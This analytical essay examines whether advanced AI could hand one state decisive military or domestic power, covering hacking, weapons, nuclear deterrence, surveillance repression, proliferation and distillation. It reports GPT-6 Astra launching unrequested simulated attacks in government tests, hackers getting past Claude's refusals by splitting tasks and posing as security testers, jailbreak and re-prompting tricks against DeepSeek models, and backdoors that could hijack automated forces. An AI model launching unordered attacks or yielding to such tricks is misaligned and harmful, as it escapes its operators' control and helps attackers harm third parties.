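In September 2026 the Institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before release with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other organisations install, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, but nobody had asked for them and the targets were out of bounds. A government hoping to use such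 a model as a weapon would welcome the skill, but would also have to worry about the model launching attacks it had not ordered.

Outsiders may also misjudge a holder's capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, and the form on general sale has extra safeguards against dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. General ability is also an unreliable guide to hacking ability. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Opus 5 rivals Anthropic's larger models on many practical tasks but is weaker at offensive hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

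Amodei thinks defence against cyberattacks has some hope of keeping up with offence, except against a country with the world's best AI, because others would be defending themselves with weaker tools. Even so, hacking alone probably could not give one state control over the rest. Victims can disconnect machines, repair them and find the intruder. Russian hackers cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and engineers restored it within hours. A much better attack might do far more damage, but the attacker would still need some other way to turn the disruption into lasting control.

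### New weapons

Aschenbrenner asserted that AI would compress a century of military progress into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue more fully for such a compression in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. By their estimate, the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They calculate that a 10,000-fold increase in research effort over ten years would produce a century of progress, even allowing for slow experiments. They expect at least a ten-billion-fold increase in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which is so far above the required increase that their conclusion would hold despite large errors in the estimates.

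The first holder's advantage would disappear at any step that extra thinking cannot speed up, and developing and fielding weapons involves several such steps. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the sceptics' point that even a brilliant design must be procured and produced before soldiers can use it. The coalition that won the Gulf War had already built its weapons and trained with them.

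In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's illustrations, automated factories build more factories, and their number doubles roughly every two and a half years. A 12-month lead would then give the first holder only about a third more factories than its rival. If performance on a benchmark doubled every four months, the same lead would make the first holder eight times as good at whatever the benchmark measures. They think industrial growth could eventually become much faster, and with a six-month doubling time, a 12-month lead would mean four times as many factories. But that advantage would take time to build up, so a lead of a few months would produce designs long before it produced an army.

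Some weapons need very little industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that an insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside one large aircraft hangar, and an engineered pathogen would need even less space. Such weapons would be much more useful for killing or threatening people than for governing them.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any of this would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, identify two conditions for what they call a decisive military advantage. They assume that both hold for the sake of argument, and do not claim to have shown it:

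1. Superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If the gains are gradual, other states can develop their own systems and keep rough parity.
2. It must undermine existing deterrents, so that a nuclear power can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

They add that rivals must not see the leap coming early enough to stop it by attacking or coercing the leader.

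Amodei doubts that the nuclear deterrent is secure. He suggests that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. It might also let a country take over others through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He admits these things may not be feasible. Aschenbrenner is more confident in *Situational Awareness*, where he imagines millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging nuclear forces and robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

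If a surprise attack destroys 95 per cent of a rival's 200 warheads and missile defences stop 90 per cent of the rest, one still gets through. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States, though it might win an all-out war with China, is unwilling to risk losing even one major city. An attacker would therefore need almost perfect weapons, and would have to be confident in them without ever having tried them together. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if superintelligence planned them. A frightened state could add launchers or decoys, for example, but these take time to build, so they would help less if the leap in AI capability were sudden.

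Amodei also argues that an attacker might not need a breakthrough against submarines. It could bet that its victim would not retaliate with nuclear weapons, because it is unclear whether a democracy would start a nuclear war to stop a swarm of drones. This is plausible for a limited attack but less so for outright conquest, which nuclear weapons are meant to prevent. A first holder might therefore take a good deal from nuclear powers in small steps without being able to conquer them.

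### Invention, diffusion and the missing finish line

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power only as they spread through an economy. This takes decades, and the country that adopts them most widely gains the most. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to focus on who invents a technology first. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity, in Ding's account, because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and put machine tools into factories across the country. He and Allan Dafoe have made a similar argument about electricity's effect on armies.

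If AI follows this pattern, a two-year lead in models matters less than the supply of engineers and the willingness of firms and armies to reorganise. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state leading AI development would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage if the technology spread gradually, as in the Industrial Revolution. So far the evidence mostly favours Ding. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

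The usual reply to Ding is that electricity spread slowly because people had to learn to use it and redesign their factories around it, whereas AI that can do an engineer's work could do much of the redesign itself. This might shorten the delay, though some soldiers, managers and voters would still object to being reorganised. Ding's argument also applies better to some of the four mechanisms than to others. It is strong against the idea that a new model quickly makes an army superior, but much weaker against hacking or automated AI research, which a small group with a large data centre could do without changing the rest of the economy.

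Others object that the leader never reaches a point where it has won, because AI improves continuously and a rival that arrives a year later gets the same capability. This is right about most uses of AI. A country can still benefit from a new drug that another country discovered first. But if a particular capability, such as disarming a nuclear rival, were decisive, a leader 12 months ahead would be the only one to have it during that time. Whether it had won would depend on what it could do in those months and whether its government was willing to do it.

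### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for 49 months after its first test in July 1945. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, had lost about 27 million people in the war. If sole possession of a weapon were enough to give one state a decisive strategic advantage, it should have done so then.

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about the bomb and gave no ground on Romania or Bulgaria. Over the next three years, communist governments took full control of most of eastern Europe. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although they could not carry atomic bombs. The United States and its allies defeated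 the blockade by flying in food and coal.

The bomb may have been better at deterring the Soviet Union than at compelling it. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the transport planes over Berlin, and they never invaded western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have tried. Soviet troops did leave northern Iran in 1946 under American pressure. Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of it.

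These results were meagre partly because the United States had very few bombs. It had about nine in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and a large team needed roughly two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and would not seriously hinder the Soviet army's advance into western Europe. The United States had invented the bomb years before it could produce enough of them for a decisive war.

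Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. In early 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any non-allied country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of the bomb. Truman's government never adopted preventive war as policy. Many officials thought it immoral, and the Harmon committee's findings suggest that it would also have meant a long war with very heavy losses.

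The US government tried to turn its temporary lead into a permanent arrangement. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not agree to it. Stalin responded by continuing to build his own bomb. Aschenbrenner's proposal to negotiate from a commanding lead resembles Baruch's plan.

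The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The bomb nearly copied the one dropped on Nagasaki, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had given the Soviets much of the design. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead in AI similarly short. Stealing a model could be even more useful than stealing a bomb design, since a thief with enough compute would have a finished product.

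Those who expect more from AI can reply that the bomb was poorly suited to coercion, because a threat to destroy Moscow over the government of Romania was not believable. A state that could use AI to disable a rival's banks or missiles for a day could make smaller threats and carry them out. AI might also speed up weapons production, which was slow enough to hold the Americans back. These differences are real, but they are predictions about systems that do not yet exist. The United States was also restrained enough to reject Groves's suggestion, and a harsher government with the same monopoly might have attacked despite the likely losses.

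## What an unrestrained government could do with advanced AI

An unrestrained government could also use advanced AI against its own people. To do this, it would only need to be much stronger than its citizens, even if it had no lead over any other country.

Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In 1989 the Stasi, the East German secret police, had about 91,000 employees and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces waiting nearby let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In Romania that December, the army fired on demonstrators for several days and then changed sides. Three days later a firing squad shot Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had ruled for 24 years.

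*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even a dictator needs a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can desert him. AI systems that did their work would remove this limit on his power, as Amodei also argues.

Amodei worries most about four tools: surveillance, propaganda, fully autonomous weapons and strategic advice. Only the weapons would replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. The other three would make a ruler less likely to need to order anyone shot, because he could use surveillance to find opponents early, propaganda to change people's minds, or strategic advice to avoid mistakes that provoke revolts.

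### Surveillance in Xinjiang and Moscow

Surveillance is the most developed of the four. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in six countries, using audits, leaked material, procurement notices and investigative reports. One is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live. It combines biometric and medical records, utility use, location data, phone communications and a database of second-hand cars. Some of the cameras that feed it run software designed to pick out Uyghur faces. Officials can also record religious activity in it, such as donating to a mosque or preaching without permission.

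The method for deciding whom to detain was much cruder. Sania and colleagues report that the platform applied simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions, and that some of the indicators were arbitrary. According to a leaked government bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to camps for what they called education and training.

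People still carried out the detentions. Xinjiang's government advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs in about a year while it was building the system, so it was using the technology to direct a growing number of enforcers, not to replace them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes the result as repression at a scale humans alone could not achieve. That may be true of the monitoring, but Stalin's police arrested about 1.5 million people in 1937 and 1938 using paper files.

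Moscow's facial recognition system, Sfera, began as a way for metro passengers to pay. Police later used it for work that would once have required informants. By 2022 they had used it to detain 141 people over protests. Residents who had joined earlier demonstrations also reported that police arrested them before major public holidays, when they had not yet done anything.

Sania and colleagues conclude that such uses do not require highly capable models, and they found some of the same features in systems that democracies run. These findings support the fear of repression but weaken the case for addressing it by controlling frontier AI, because the Chinese and Russian police already have what they need for these uses.

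Amodei goes much further. He thinks powerful AI could break into almost any computer system, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. Reading the communications is the most plausible part. The Stasi employed people to steam open letters, and language models can already sort text in bulk. A government that controls its own phone networks would have to break into few systems to get the messages.

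### What facial recognition did to protest

Whether surveillance prevents unrest is hard to measure, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) is the best attempt. It uses a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, and matches them by place and date with nearly three million government contracts, including 28,023 between public security agencies and makers of facial-recognition AI.

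Unrest led police to buy more facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more in the next quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest that local weather helped to explain, since a storm can keep people at home but would not obviously affect police budgets. The estimated effect was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

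They used the weather again to test whether the purchases worked. Some weather makes protest more likely, and they checked whether it had less effect in places that already owned more of the technology. One standard deviation more police AI reduced the effect by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made a clear difference. The result for AI alone is only weakly significant in the simplest analysis, but it becomes more significant after adjusting for population.

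Another of their results comes closest to a direct test of the argument from enforcers. A year after a police department bought facial-recognition AI, it was hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The opposite happened in Xinjiang, perhaps because the region was building a police state from a much lower base while others were trying to save money.

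Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of winning their first police contract after local unrest, firms were producing about 49 per cent more software, much of it for commercial customers, and were three times as likely to start exporting. So a government that buys AI for political control may also help its country's firms get better at making it, at least in facial recognition.

The study's evidence is limited because it counts contracts and has no data on how the police used the technology. Censorship might also hide unrest in the places that spend most on control, although Beraja and colleagues found similar results for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest. They do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. In November 2022 crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against pandemic restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most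 of the restrictions within weeks.

### Propaganda, weapons and advice

The clearest present use of AI in propaganda is to limit what people can learn. Chinese rules from 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot declines to discuss the Tiananmen killings. Amodei expects a much stronger form of propaganda, in which a personal AI agent gets to know someone over years and shapes all of their opinions. He thinks this could effectively brainwash many people, perhaps most. His evidence is that some users have already fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions after talking to them. These cases show that a chatbot can powerfully affect some people, but not that a government could instil a chosen belief in a whole population. However, a government, unlike an advertiser, could ban every competing source.

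Autonomous weapons cannot yet replace soldiers. Both sides in the war in Ukraine use huge numbers of drones, but people steer most of them. Dario Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Building that many would require industrial growth, which tends to lag behind advances in software. Controlling a country also involves searching houses and guarding prisoners, which flying drones do badly.

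A government could weaken the human limit well before it had such a force. Israel's army used a system called Lavender to recommend people in Gaza as targets, with a reported error rate of 10 per cent. According to investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues, analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the target was male. The army says its analysts verify targets against international law. If the reports are right, a person can remain formally responsible for a killing without being much of a check on it.

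Strategic advice is the most speculative of the four tools. Amodei calls it a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany, and expects it to improve diplomacy, military planning and the use of the other three. A dictator might ask an AI which general to promote or which grievance to settle before it causes a revolt. Governments rarely disclose how they use AI for such decisions, so there is little evidence either way.

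### How states have used frontier models

Most public evidence of how governments use the newest AI models comes from American AI companies. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It believed the Chinese state had sponsored the hackers, and estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. A month earlier OpenAI had reported banning an account with apparent links to the Chinese government. The user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. There is no public evidence that anyone built the system.

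Anthropic's policy paper also says that the Chinese army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking. Anthropic is an interested party, and buying the models does not show that the swarms work. The paper adds that a government could field a new military capability within weeks, which is believable for hacking but much less so for anything an army has to manufacture.

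Little of this is specific to unrestrained governments. American agencies also hack foreign governments, and Anthropic supplies AI to the American military. Of these cases, only the proposal to track Uyghurs directly concerns domestic repression. However, the record is probably incomplete, because OpenAI and Anthropic can see only the misuse of their own products and not, for example, a police force running a Chinese model on its own computers.

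### Unrest, coups and succession

Writers on AI use "lock-in" to describe a regime entrenching itself so firmly that it could last for an extremely long time. Such a regime would have to survive everything that usually ends dictatorships. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. The evidence on facial recognition and protest therefore concerns uprisings, the less common of these two threats.

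An automated force under the ruler's control would help against both mass protests and coups. The marchers in Leipzig succeeded because the men facing them were unwilling to shoot, and an automated force has no conscience to appeal to. A coup needs officers who can bring troops with them, and they would have none to bring if only the ruler controlled the weapons. Surveillance of the elite would also make it dangerous to propose a plot.

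Succession is a risk for such a regime because a new leader can change course, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries partly because people can copy the text unchanged, and a regime could preserve its AI officials in the same way.

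The regime would still have to decide what the model should be loyal to. If it obeyed only one man, his death would leave the army without a commander. If it obeyed whoever held his office, a rival who took the office would get the army as well. A model loyal to a doctrine might turn against the ruler. The regime would also need to update the model to keep up with foreign rivals, and each update would give somebody a chance to alter its loyalties. A dictatorship of this kind could plausibly outlast any that has existed, but it would not necessarily be permanent.

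### Several such regimes at once

A government could use advanced AI to repress its own citizens without being able to conquer other countries. It would only need to overpower people who have no army and very little compute, rather than other armed states, some of which have nuclear weapons. Three governments with equally good AI could deter one another while each was far too strong for its own people to remove. This reasoning underlies Amodei's fear of rival autocratic spheres.

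Governments that can't build such systems may be able to buy them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importers. The researchers searched company announcements and news reports for deals, and each deal was then checked by a person. China made the most sales (250), followed by the United States (215).

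China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after accounting for the pattern of its other high-technology exports. American sales showed no such bias. Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy from China in years of unrest, and these purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their elections.

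The cameras may not have caused the decline, because a government that is cracking down might buy cameras and rig elections for the same reason. The data also stop in 2021 and include sales with no obvious link to repression, such as security equipment from the German company Bosch for a bridge between Hong Kong and Macau. China made only about 15 per cent of the sales, so most buyers could have found another supplier. Still, the pattern is consistent with repression spreading through trade.

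### Whether the machinery would work

On 21 December 1989, the day before he lost the army, Ceaușescu called a mass rally in Bucharest to demonstrate his support, and the crowd began to boo. Dictators who punish people for reporting bad news tend not to receive it. An AI system trained on censored text and falsified reports might give them information that is just as unreliable.

Surveillance could show a ruler what people say in private, making him less dependent on what they tell officials. Tim Hwang, in a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also suggests that authoritarian states may have easier access to data than democracies. But people who know the government is listening become careful in private too, and a model trained to please its user may give him the answers he wants, as his officials do. Poor information would probably do more harm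 to a dictator's economic policy than to his repression. The police in Xinjiang detained huge numbers of people despite using poor indicators, because a government willing to imprison innocent people can tolerate many false alarms.

An automated force might also be no more loyal than a human one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which makes the case for lock-in, also describes how someone could take over such a force through hidden instructions, a backdoor or a cyberattack. A foreign enemy would have a strong reason to try, since success would let it control the weapons as well as disable them. The models might also misbehave without tampering, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did when it launched unrequested attacks in British tests.

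A ruler could respond by testing each model in thousands of staged emergencies, which he cannot do with a general, and by dividing his forces among separate systems that watch one another. Testing is not fully reassuring because, as Amodei points out, models can behave differently in different circumstances. If every unit runs the same model, they all share any flaw, whereas human armies usually mutiny a few units at a time. The ruler would also depend on the engineers who maintain the system. This is the most serious difficulty for lock-in, but it offers citizens little protection, because whoever captured the force could use it against them in the same way.

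Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, with uneven results. Anthropic cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The test measures how well a model resists an outsider, but a government that has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Users can also hide the purpose of a task. The hackers Anthropic caught in 2025 divided their operation into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude that it was helping a security company test its defences. Refusal is therefore most useful when a company outside the government's control runs the model and can close the account.

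Wide access to AI could also help dissidents. Beraja and colleagues' study of China cites research showing that social media have supported protest movements in many countries. An AI assistant could explain encryption to a dissident or let a few volunteers do the work of a large organisation. Amodei doubts that the population would have AI as powerful as the government's. Even if dissidents had the same model, the government would also have the phone records, the prisons and far more compute. Hwang proposes that democracies fund research to make machine learning less useful for social control, which might reduce this disadvantage. Access to AI is likely to help dissidents most in weak democracies, where the opposition can still meet and publish, and least in places like Xinjiang, where the police already monitor people's phones.

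## How the capability would spread to more states

A dictator who wanted the most powerful tools on Amodei's list would need frontier capability, which very few countries can build. The others would get it through proliferation, its spread from the first holder to more states. A government can build its own model, download or steal someone else's, train a model on another model's answers, or ask an ally to supply one. In nearly every case, the government also needs compute, and how much depends on what it wants to do with the model.

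### Building a model

A state that develops its own model needs large data centres, electricity, training data and people who know how to use them. Published research and engineers who change employers can save it time. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, compares Chinese companies to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. The companies read American papers and blog posts, and some ideas reach them through San Francisco house parties. They also save money by waiting, because the new training data and practice tasks that frontier laboratories buy at a premium often go on wider sale months later at a much lower price.

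Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) argues that ideas alone probably could not make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would still need its own training run, which might take three months, while the leader moved further ahead. The follower also has to find out what works. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy the results.

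China has the researchers to develop frontier AI. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, and more of them now stay. Few other states could staff a frontier laboratory from their own universities.

### Downloading a model

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Downloading one is the easiest route for a government with no AI industry, because it gets a finished model for free. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, points out that once the weights are out, a developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The model's own refusals also offer little protection. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally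 refused a hacking task, the Institute's testers asked again a few times until it agreed, and did not have to retrain it.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's makers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

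Running one copy of an open-weight model is cheap for a government. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so about 20 chips can hold the model. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.5. A government could make ten thousand attempts with GLM-5.2 for less than half a million dollars. Reading a whole population's messages or running an automated research programme would take far more chips. Open-weight release therefore spreads hacking ability widely, but only states that already have large data centres gain the capabilities that need the most computing power.

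Spread through published models also depends on a handful of companies. Most Chinese developers publish their best models, but Anthropic says Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping theirs private. If they did, other governments would still have every model already published but fall further behind with each new generation.

### Theft and supply by a patron

A state that steals a model's weights can run the model just as if it had downloaded them, but it can take a newer model that the owner never meant to release. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. An intelligence service would keep its copy secret, so the public record is a poor guide to how often models are stolen. Even with enough compute to run the model, a thief without the training methods and data would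 struggle to produce the next version. Theft would therefore help China, which has large data centres and experienced engineers, much more than it would help a small state.

An ally or patron can supply model weights, chips or access to a model over the internet. Remote access is the only option that doesn't require the recipient to have its own compute. It also gives the patron the most control, because the patron can see the recipient's queries and cut off access. Chips are harder to take back. If a company builds a data centre abroad, the host government could one day seize it, as Amodei warns, whatever the contract says about who may use it.

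### The current gap

Most published figures for the gap measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The second measure is a forecast, and it could be longer than the first if the follower runs short of chips.

The figures also come from different comparisons. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses its Capabilities Index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, regardless of country. UK AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models with closed models on hacking alone. CAISI, the American government centre that tests AI models, compared China's DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading American models in five fields, including mathematics and hacking.

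| Comparison | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 against closed models, hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, general ability | CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 months |
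| Chinese and American models, average over time | Epoch AI, as reported by ChinaTalk, December 2026 | about 7 months |

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as two-month-old American models. On CAISI's tests it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. It scored 74 per cent to GPT-5.5's 81 on a well-known public programming test, but 44 to 78 on a private one built by CAISI. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Developers may be training for the public tests, deliberately or not. Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch run every model in a simple standard set-up rather than in the coding tools companies train them for. This could distort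 the comparison, although it may handicap American models as well.

Separate estimates for China's closed models are scarce. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.6 Max in April 2026 without publishing its weights. It scores 150.2 in Epoch's table, level with GPT-5 from August 2025, which puts it about eight months behind. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on the same day and scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but there was no sign that China was holding back a much better model. American companies hold back some of their best models for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

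*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was worse at hacking than the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote when the model came out that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. In the joint tests, the best American models gained full control of the target software in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. However, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which only four closed models had done in earlier tests.

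By November the gap seemed more likely to widen than to close. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could reach nine months, because Washington had restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad and American laboratories had made their models harder to copy. A month earlier, the state-owned China Daily had claimed in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the difference in performance had shrunk to about 3 per cent. A percentage gap in test scores cannot be converted directly into months, since the last few points may be the hardest to gain.

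### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of that model's ability. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, records the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers customers a tool for it.

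In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work. A model with 32 billion parameters solved 47 per cent of the problems on a hard mathematics exam after DeepSeek trained it to reason by trial and error. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its much larger R1 model, the score was 73 per cent. Distillation still requires a capable starting model and enough compute to train it, and Anthropic concedes that the method does not work below some minimum of compute.

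The dispute is about distilling a model without its developer's permission. OpenAI accused Chinese competitors of this on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic did the same on 23 February. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report as the most detailed. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer in China. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these exchanges, mostly on multi-step programming tasks. In September, Anthropic alleged that Alibaba had run a larger campaign, with 151 million exchanges.

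The US government has made similar accusations. The White House alleged industrial-scale campaigns in a memorandum of 23 April, and in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese companies, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

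The numbers of accounts and exchanges come from the laboratories' own records, which outsiders cannot check, and the laboratories want protection from cheaper rivals and tighter controls on China. In November, the Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* presented better independent evidence, from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents describe researchers using American models to write answers and code for training Chinese ones, companies selling software to automate the process, and officials encouraging the use of distillation in manufacturing. They show that the practice is widespread, but not how much it has contributed to China's best models.

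China's commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. But a US official told Reuters that at a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no concrete commitment.

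The Chinese are right that Americans use distillation too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes how the American company Thinking Machines used material from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, while the Chinese companies are accused of using false accounts to get around a ban. The White House also accepts the technique itself. LawAI quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, calling legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

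Premise 3 depends more on how much distillation helps China than on whether it is legal. The most careful estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and is summarised by ChinaTalk. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which would leave a gap close to the one Epoch measures. This match supports the estimate but does not prove it, because more efficient Chinese training methods could also explain the smaller gap. ChinaTalk doubts that explanation, since laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and should find such methods sooner.

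Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, disagrees with this whole argument, saying that answers from a frontier model are good for starting a new model on reasoning but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. The quantities partly support both sides. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, so the alleged 16 million exchanges would yield 160 to 400 billion tokens. That is only 1 to 3 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used for the basic training of its V3 model. But it would be a large amount for the later stage, in which developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks, as the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment suggest.

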